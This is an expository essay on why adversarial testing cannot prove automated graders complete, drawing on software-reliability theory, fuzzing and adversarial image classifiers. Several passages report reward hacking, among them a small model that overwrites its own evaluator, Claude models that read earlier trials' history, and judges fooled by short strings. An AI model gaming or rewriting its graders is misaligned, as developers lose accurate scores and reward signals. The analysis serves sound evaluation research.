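# The limits of adversarial testing of automated graders

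## Automated graders, their errors, and what completeness would mean

An automated grader is a procedure that decides, without a person looking at each case, whether a piece of work is good enough. Its input, called a submission, may be an answer to a mathematics question, a program, a formal proof, or the full record of a run by an AI agent (a language model that works through a task with tools such as a file system or a web browser). The grader returns a pass, a fail or a score.

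AI developers use graders to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and publish the share of tasks each model passes. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded outputs more likely, the grader supplies the reward. Developers also use graders to keep only passing solutions as data for the next model, or to block outputs that look harmful. Wrong verdicts distort benchmark scores, but they have a larger effect in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the model learns whatever the grader rewards, not what its designer intended.

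### Kinds of grader

- An answer checker finds the final answer in a response and compares it with a reference answer, allowing for some differences in notation.
- A test suite runs a submitted program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For agents the same idea becomes a check of the final state, for instance whether the reservation now exists in the airline's database.
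- A proof checker, such as the core of the Lean proof assistant, confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Whether that statement expresses the problem someone had in mind is a separate matter.
- A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, say violent and harmless text.
- A reward model gives a numerical score that another model then learns to raise. Developers usually fit it to human preferences or labels.
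- A judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to grade, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

Verifiers are ordinary programs, such as answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers. Anthropic (2026), in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends them wherever the task allows because they are fast, cheap and reproducible, but warns that they may reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Judges handle open-ended work better, but they cost more, vary from run to run, and need calibration against human graders.

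### Two directions of error

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The designers want it to return the same numbers in ascending order, each as often as it appeared in the input. This is the intended standard, which is what the designers mean the grader to check, as they would apply it on reflection. The grader runs three tests, on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list, and compares the printed output with stored text.

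One programmer submits code that sorts the list but also removes repeated numbers. None of the three test lists contains a repeat, so the program passes. This is a false positive, a submission that the grader accepts but the intended standard rejects. Another programmer's code sorts correctly but fails because it prints "1 2 3" where the stored text has "[1, 2, 3]", which is a false negative.

The written criterion can also be wrong. If the designer drops the tests and checks exactly, on every input, that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, then a program that always returns an empty list passes. This is a specification error, because the check applies the wrong criterion without making any mistakes. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) make the same distinction in their theory of software testing. They use "specification" to mean an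 idealised notion of correctness, and they expect the requirements people write down to differ from it.

False negatives over formatting can distort a model's score. Staats and colleagues give the example of a checker that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in an application where the difference is harmless. Anthropic found the same problem in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, where the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The company's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42%, then 95% after a researcher repaired the grading and some ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less constrained set of tools. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the grading repairs alone, but anyone relying on the first score would have badly misjudged the model.

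How to classify a grader's verdict sometimes depends on whose intention counts. On a flight-booking task, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic regards the solution as better for the user, which would make the verdict a false negative. An airline might well consider the verdict correct.

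Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that, in mathematics, rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers and language-model judges tend to credit wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite the team's figures for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, on which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The type of grader doesn't determine which error is more common, since one reward model in the survey rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that it depends on what a grader checks and who built it.

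### Attack, patch and renewed attack

Adversarial testing is a search for submissions that the grader judges incorrectly. An exploit is a way to pass without meeting the intended standard. A patch is a change to the grader, made by editing or retraining it, that is meant to fix errors already found.

Adding [2, 2, 1] to the sorting grader's tests makes the program that drops repeats fail. But every number in the four tests has a single digit, so a program that compares numbers as text, and therefore puts 10 before 9, still passes. A test with a longer number can catch that program, but then the search for other wrong programs that pass starts again. Patches can also introduce new errors. If the designer makes the grader ignore brackets, commas and spaces so that "1 2 3" passes, then [3, 12] and [31, 2] both become "312", and the grader treats them as the same answer.

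When the grader is a model, patching it usually means retraining it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu on judges that approve wrong answers when certain short strings appear. Retraining a judge on the strings found so far cut the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31% in the retrained judges. Whether more rounds of retraining could make the fix complete depends on how completeness is defined.

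### Three claims that go by the name of completeness

Write s(x) for the verdict of the intended standard on a submission x and g(x) for the grader's verdict, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Someone who calls a grader complete, or says that it now works, may be making any of these claims:

- The grader makes no error on any possible submission: g(x) = s(x) for every x it could receive. This is a complete grader in the full sense.
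- A stated attacker finds no error within a stated budget. The claim has to name what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. A blind attacker sees only the task; a verifier-aware attacker can also read the verifier's code.
- The error rate stays below a stated bound on a stated distribution: when submissions come from a distribution D, the probability that g(x) ≠ s(x) is at most ε.

A complete grader satisfies all of these claims, but no other inference between them holds. If honest programmers almost never drop repeats or make formatting slips, the sorting grader's error rate on their work may be well under 1%, even though a verifier-aware attacker beats it on the first try with a program that contains three stored answers and does no sorting. Conversely, an attacker who looks only for wrong programs that pass may find nothing in a grader that rejects half of all correct programs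 because of their brackets. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that graders built from language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of mathematical answers, but easier to exploit once another model was trained against them.

An attack success rate means little without the attacker's budget. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker tried to get bug fixes known to be wrong past the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could iterate. The distribution of solutions being graded matters as much. For one grader that worked without reference answers, the share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them grew stronger.

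Software testers follow logicians in using "complete" more narrowly. Staats and colleagues define a grader as complete if it accepts everything correct (s(x) = 1 implies g(x) = 1) and sound if it accepts nothing incorrect (g(x) = 1 implies s(x) = 1). Either property is trivial to get alone, since a grader that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. They call a grader with both properties "perfect", which is what "complete" means in the first claim above. They observe that most graders in software testing are designed to accept all correct behaviour but are rarely sound, because they check only part of what a program does. Rule-based mathematics checkers tend to make the opposite error. Nearly every answer they accept is correct, but they reject a fair number of correct answers.

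### Four places where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi trace grader errors to the reference answer, the step that extracts the submitted answer, the checker, and access that lets a submission alter the grader.

A wrong or incomplete reference answer makes even an exact comparison unreliable. In one study in the survey, Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. They had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison failed. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

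Before a checker can compare answers, it has to extract the answer from the response and convert it to a standard form, and small settings make a large difference at this stage. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used verifiers on reference answers paired with mathematically equivalent rewrites. On identical inputs, acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures on input within the checker's declared scope.

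The checker can also be wrong. Xin's audit found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, as a tolerance of one part in ten thousand would. Another common error is to write tests around a single reference solution. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests that check for a specific software library instead of the output, and one written on the assumption that a person is shorter than three metres. A checker can also contradict the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

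A grader with sound logic can still fail because of what a submission can access when it runs. If the submitted program can write to the test files, it can replace the tests. In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Sometimes read access is enough. Anthropic noticed its Claude models gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the version history left by earlier trials.

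### The test oracle problem

All these error counts assume that somebody knows the right verdict. Software engineers call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define soundness and completeness against a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A grader is itself a test oracle, so confirming that it has made an error requires another judgement, which may also be wrong.

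The original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, accepted 15.30% of the programs from one model that an extended test suite rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of these apparent false positives proved wrong on inspection, so the extended suite made errors too. Comparing several trusted programs with one another does not reliably identify errors either. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) treats disagreement among accepted programs only as disagreement, because those programs may share hidden defects.

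Statistical checks can miss errors that reading the raw text reveals. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, set out to measure judges' biases using pairs of answers, one faithful and one made-up. One judge picked the faithful answer 96% of the time in English but only about 64% in Turkish. This gap was an artefact of a length setting that had cut many of the made-up Turkish answers down to a few words. It persisted in a sample ten times larger, and a controlled swap of the model that had written the answers seemed to confirm it. Ballı discovered the problem only by reading the raw text.

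Part of the problem can be avoided by using submissions whose correct verdict follows from how they were built. Xin's rewrites preserve mathematical meaning by construction, so a rejection is a false negative and no person has to adjudicate, as long as the intended standard does not itself demand a particular form. Some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon, which is a false positive because a colon answers no question. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) turns the idea into routine controls for agent benchmarks: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and grading must not change the database.

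The last of these caught a serious fault. The reward function of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, replays the reference solution in the database and never restores the earlier state. Chen's own software scored each run after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The measured success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own software reads the result at the right time and is unaffected, so Chen calls this an integration failure.

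Such controls cover correct answers in unusual notation and answers that are plainly empty. A program with a subtle bug or a proof of a slightly wrong theorem falls between these, and somebody has to decide whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues name the human as the final source of that decision, and allow that one could define correctness as what a human says. That definition removes the problem only on paper, because people disagree. Anthropic's working rule is that a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Experts' time is expensive, but training needs some such check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training with an automatic verifier is in general insufficient to detect the wrong answers the verifier accepts. The paper's remedy requires audits that supply separate information about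 which answers are correct.

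## Software testing: why the last faults take longest to find

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He knew this was a little too strong. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he discussed exceptions in the same text. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. For instance, there are only 1,111 lists of at most three single digits, and a program that sorts them all correctly has no bugs on those lists. It may still fail on a list of four numbers, or on one that contains the number 10.

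Testers can't try every program, proof or essay that a grader might receive, so they have to sample. Reliability engineers have calculated what sampling can achieve for ordinary software. Their calculations also apply to graders if a "fault" means a flaw that produces wrong verdicts on some set of submissions, and a "failure" means one such verdict.

### How quickly testing removes faults

Suppose a program starts with N faults, fault i causes failures at an average rate of λ_i per hour of use, and someone repairs each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The chance that fault i causes no failure in t hours, and therefore survives, is exp(−λ_i·t). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is λ_i·exp(−λ_i·t), and the program's expected failure rate is the sum of these terms over all N faults.

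Nobody knows the individual rates, but Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) that one can do without them. For a fixed t, the term λ·exp(−λt) is small when λ is large, because testers have almost certainly found the fault already, and when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes trouble. Differentiating with respect to λ gives exp(−λt)·(1 − λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t, where the term reaches its maximum of 1/(e·t), with e about 2.718. N faults therefore contribute at most N/(e·t), whatever their rates.

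With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), which is about 0.037 failures an hour, or one every 27 hours. Ten times as much testing lowers the bound to one failure every 272 hours.

The calculation for single faults shows which ones are left after 1,000 hours:

| The fault causes one failure in | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours of testing | Expected contribution afterwards (failures per hour) |
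|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99.9% | 0.000001 |

If all 100 faults were of the rarest kind in the table, the program would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which most users would call reliable. Yet testing would have left nearly all of the faults in place. The bound limits how often a program fails in use, but not how many faults remain.

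The bound is also a worst case, which a program reaches only if all its faults have the same rate, 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate could be about four times lower than the bound. They compared the theory with several sets of records. In PODS, an experiment with three versions of one program and 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. A telephone switch in field use sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but its reliability then fell, apparently when engineers installed it at new sites with different patterns of use. For these comparisons, they used either a fault count known in hindsight or an assumed count about 50% higher than testers had found. The data therefore support the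 shape of the curve better than its use as a forecast.

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a 1999 technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball, addresses a puzzle about large systems. The chance that any single bug survives falls exponentially with testing, but the chance that the t-th test of a large system fails falls only as k/t, for some constant k. An engineer named Adams first measured this slower decline in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. It occurs because large systems have bugs at every level of rarity. If there are as many bugs that surface once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and so on, then the density of bugs that surface at rate λ is k/λ. Integrating λ·(k/λ)·exp(−λt) over all rates gives k/t.

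Under this law, the number of bugs that testers have removed grows as k ln t, where t is total testing time. If k = 10, testers find about 23 more bugs each time total testing time increases tenfold. After the first 100 hours, they need another 900 hours to find the next 23 bugs, 9,000 more to find the 23 after that, and 90,000 more to find another 23.

The failure rate can fall faster than k/t. Bishop and Bloomfield work out a case in which the fault rates follow an exponential distribution and the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t². Brady and colleagues' claim that k/t growth is the best possible under often reasonable assumptions is therefore too strong as a general rule. The slower k/t decline depends on a steady supply of ever rarer faults. Adams found such a supply over several orders of magnitude in commercial software, but whether a particular grader has one is an empirical question.

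### What a clean run of tests can prove

A tester who finds no errors can still put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a grader errs with probability p on each submission, and the submissions are independent draws from the same source. The chance that n of them in a row produce no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

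Three hundred correct verdicts in a row support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. A claim of at most one error in a million requires three million correct verdicts in a row. If the tester sees a single error, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million verdicts. Somebody also has to know the right verdict in each case. At one minute per submission, three million verdicts would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. AI agents acting as testers can lower the cost of each trial but not the number of trials required.

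Repairs make the last faults take even longer to find. A patched grader is a different program, so earlier tests that found no fault count as evidence about it only if the patch couldn't have changed their results. The PODS testers reran their tests from the beginning after every correction.

In the early 1990s Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing can't establish the reliability people want from software in aircraft or nuclear plants. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Brady and colleagues credit Butler and Finelli with the working rule that a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes at least 10,000 hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini looked at the ratio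 of testing time to the reliability achieved, which Bishop and Bloomfield report as the "heroic debug" factor. In some records the ratio kept rising, so reliability grew more slowly than testing time.

*Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes this argument as one of the main objections to President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence, a complex system that nobody could have fully tested before it was needed.

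Bayesian statistics doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed unless the tester starts with other evidence, such as the machine-checked proofs behind verified compilers. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate (a uniform prior) and sees no failures in t hours should give even odds that the system survives another t hours. By the same calculation, after a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next million is about one in a thousand.

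### An attacker needs only one bug

All of this concerns ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the program fail. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson applies the same statistics to an attacker and a defender who are both looking for bugs. His imaginary product has a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing, so on average one of them surfaces every thousand hours. Paddy, the attacker, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year and so finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours of testing a year.

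Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high. At one bug per thousand hours, Brian finds 10,000 bugs in 10 million hours, or 1% of the total, so his chance of having found Paddy's is 1%.

The textbook chapter repeats the example with consistent figures. In a year, the attacker now spends 10,000 hours testing and finds 10 bugs, while the defender spends 100 million hours, 10,000 times as many, and finds about 100,000. The defender has roughly a 10% chance of finding any one of the attacker's bugs, and about a one in ten billion chance of finding all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular bug, the defender would need three billion hours, or thirty years at the same pace.

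An attacker has an advantage over a defender because the attacker can use any bug, while the defender has to find the particular bug the attacker found. A developer who patches a grader is in the defender's position.

Anderson considers three ways out. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred times more help, but that is still far less than the defender needs. A more promising option is a single change that removes a whole class of bugs. If 90% of the vulnerabilities are stack overflows (in which data spills past the memory set aside for it) and a new compiler blocks them, the model can perhaps count them as one vulnerability. The chapter adds that this fix took years and still isn't quite complete. The third option is to make the critical part so small that testers can find every bug in it. For a grader, barring submissions from writing to the test files removes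 a whole class of vulnerabilities, since it stops every exploit that depends on overwriting those files.

### The price of the next bug

Anderson's numbers are invented, but Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the yield of bug-hunting changes with effort. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and recording crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group had 263 programs with 58.3 million lines of code in total, and they fuzzed each program four times, for six hours each time. They fuzzed another 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, twenty times each.

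Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines from their existing logs, without running the larger fleets. They divided the time stamps by the number of machines, so that an event four hours into a run on one machine counts as an event one hour into a run on four. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic for large fleets.

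On the 263 programs, a simulated fleet of 512 machines needed less than a minute to produce the crashes that one machine had produced in just under six hours. Finding additional bugs in the same time took many more machines, because each doubling of the fleet added only a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines fitted the averages closely (R² between 97% and 99%). Some programs gained even less. On the network tool Wireshark, for example, going from eight machines to 64 brought no extra code coverage in 45 minutes.

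Adding machines here is equivalent to testing for proportionally longer, so the result also means that discoveries grow with the logarithm of testing time, as Brady and colleagues derived. Böhme and Falk give the same kind of explanation, with a few common bugs and very many rare ones. They state that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one is left. The direct evidence on vulnerabilities is limited to 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. Most of the data concern code coverage, where the pattern was broadly similar.

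Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a hypothetical. A company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines increases to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. This favors the defender, which seems to contradict Anderson.

Anderson's example and the k/t law give different results because they make different assumptions about how rare each bug is. In Anderson's example every bug is equally rare, which is one of the cases that Böhme and Falk exclude. If the defender first tests for 100 million hours and the vendor repairs all 100,000 bugs he reports, the attacker's yield drops only from ten bugs a year to nine. Under the k/t law, the same amount of testing would remove almost every bug the attacker could find. Even with k as high as 1,000, the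 attacker could expect to find a tenth of a bug in his 10,000 hours a year.

But that calculation holds only if the attacker searches the same way as the defender, which there is good reason to doubt. Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester who then takes over the "tested" software often finds important bugs quite quickly. Each tester concentrates on some of the possible inputs, and a low failure rate on those is little evidence about the rest. I find this a more convincing reason for Anderson's conclusion than his example.

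### When the submitter wants the grader to fail

The formulas assume that usage stays fixed, trials are independent, someone notices every failure, and every repair works. Bishop and Bloomfield show that moderate departures from these assumptions do little harm in the long run. If a program has several modes of use, the failure rate jumps whenever users enter a new one, but the bound holds again once testing has covered them all. A bad repair that introduces a new fault resets the testing time to zero for that fault alone. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound rises by a factor of d.

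The assumption of fixed usage fails when submitters try to deceive the verifier. A submitter who knows about a fault can trigger it every time, even if honest submissions would trigger it only once in a billion attempts. Böhme and Falk quote the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, since a fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs covers more code with a fraction of the computing power. An attacker who reads the verifier's code has a larger advantage of the same kind.

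When a model trains against the grader, its submissions aren't independent, because later ones depend on which earlier ones were rewarded. If a false positive turns up once in a million submissions before training, a training run of ten million would produce about ten at that rate. But each one is rewarded, which makes similar submissions more likely, so the error rate from before training doesn't predict the rate during it.

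The assumption that someone notices every failure is doubtful for graders even without an attacker. A crash is obvious, but a wrong pass looks just like a correct one until somebody checks it another way. Faults that nobody notices remain no matter how long testing continues.

Repairs can also add faults as fast as they remove them, as happened when the sorting grader began to ignore commas along with brackets and spaces. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes a common pattern in which software reliability improves for a while, stays level for some years and then declines as the code becomes harder to maintain. Bishop and Bloomfield mention a more extreme possibility, in which a program has infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, and testing and repair leave its failure rate unchanged. A grader that accepts free text may come closer to this than most software, because there are so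 many ways to phrase a wrong answer.

Where the assumptions hold, the same mathematics strongly supports testing. Doubling the total testing time halves Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. Testing tends to remove the most troublesome faults first, which is why early testing is so effective. For a benchmark whose submissions come from models that aren't looking for exploits, a few thousand checked verdicts can support a useful limit on the error rate. Against attackers, testing removes the exploits that are easy to find with known methods, so anyone using those methods has to work much harder to find the next one. Brady and colleagues recommend having different testers work in parallel, and the chapter likewise concludes that complex systems become reliable only after prolonged testing by diverse testers.

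## Classifiers retrained on their own failures: images and violent text

When a grader is a trained classifier, a program can both test and patch it. The program searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong, trains the classifier on them with the right labels, and searches again. Researchers call this adversarial training, and they also use it on judges and reward models. Each trial takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to work out a repair by hand.

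Image classifiers have the longest record of adversarial testing. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice can make these classifiers mistake a dog for a cat. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. If the classifier's job is to decide whether a picture shows a cat, the altered dog picture is a false positive.

### Attack and repair in one loop

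Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ in S

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker can add any change δ from the allowed set S to the image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could alter every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, a search for the worst allowed change to each image, and the minimum outside is the patch, a search for parameters that keep the average loss low despite the attack.

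Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it. One round on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. For every colour value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it two levels in that direction.
3. If a value has moved more than eight levels from the original, bring it back to eight.
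4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

The loop only works if the attack in steps 2 to 4 is close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that an isolated image with a much higher loss might exist. When they trained with a weaker attack, which altered each image in a single large step, the network learned to handle that narrow set of images but had no resistance to the attack with several steps. Small networks failed even when trained against the strong attack, and put every image in the same class.

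Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps, and 45.8% against twenty. Because the same network was tested each time, the ten-point range comes entirely from the effort put into the attack.

### The record on CIFAR-10

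Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within the limit. Testers can only report the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack found later might lower it.

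RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each entry and lowers the entry's score if a better attack becomes known. The top network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, reproduces the two entries by Gowal and colleagues in the table below. The 2023 entries appear in an older copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The attacker's limit is 8/255 throughout.

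| Year | Network by | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 figure comes from the twenty-step attack and would probably be a little lower under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose by about 28 points in seven years, and accuracy on unaltered images regained most of what it had first lost to adversarial training. These gains came from larger networks and from training on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. But an attacker still defeats the best network on more than a quarter of test images, most of which people find easy.

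RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. The pause may be due as much to where researchers have put their effort as to the difficulty of the problem. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much robustness reduces ordinary accuracy, took 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the ranking, all dating from 2018 to 2024.

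MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the 2024 network, appeared to improve on it, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the extra step then lowered the score to 73.10%, below the original network's. The same thing happened on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, where an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. AutoAttack is itself a grader, meant to measure robustness, and here it produced false positives that only an attacker who knew the defence could expose.

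### A ceiling made partly of bad labels

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far adversarial training would go with more computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of five sizes and fitted the loss under attack with a scaling law. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the law has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Larger N and D shrink the first two terms towards zero but leave E. Converted into accuracy, the remaining loss corresponds to a plateau near 90%. By their estimate, getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network had needed somewhat more than 10^21.

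To explain the plateau, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that this network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify each one. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle.

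Counting the network as wrong on such an image is a specification error in the benchmark. The formula keeps the label y fixed while the image changes, on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. That assumption did little harm with early networks. But fooling a more robust network requires changes that also matter to people, so the original label may no longer be correct.

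Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off. The match is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it much. The law extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude in computing power, and the three human raters all worked on the project. The images were also made to fool one particular network, so we can't tell from them how people would do against an attack aimed at people.

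Bad labels don't explain most of the network's failures either. Removing the 727 images raises its robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while people's accuracy rises to 96.46%. No network has yet come close enough to 90% to test the prediction.

### Errors close to every point

A classifier can be right on nearly all ordinary images and still have an error close to many of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that this must happen for one artificial dataset.

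Their data are points in n dimensions. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Both spheres are equally likely, the points are spread evenly over each, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. Let p be its accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5 but below 1. Let E be the set of points on that sphere that it gets wrong, and d(E) the average straight-line distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point in E. Then for every possible classifier,

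d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

where O(…) means "at most a constant times" and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof starts from a known result in geometry: among all error sets of a given size, a round cap lies farthest from the other points on average, like the ice around a pole. When the dimension n is large, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost the whole sphere lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore begins only about 2.33/√n above the equator, and nearly every point on the sphere is close to it.

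Under the paper's approximation, the average distance is at most 0.10 when n = 500 and the error rate is 1%, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the 0.10 limit only to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from the two spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, which by the rule of three puts its error rate below about 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence. They then used gradients to search along the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. A grader could likewise pass far more random tests than most developers could run and still have errors close to almost every input, where an attacker could find them.

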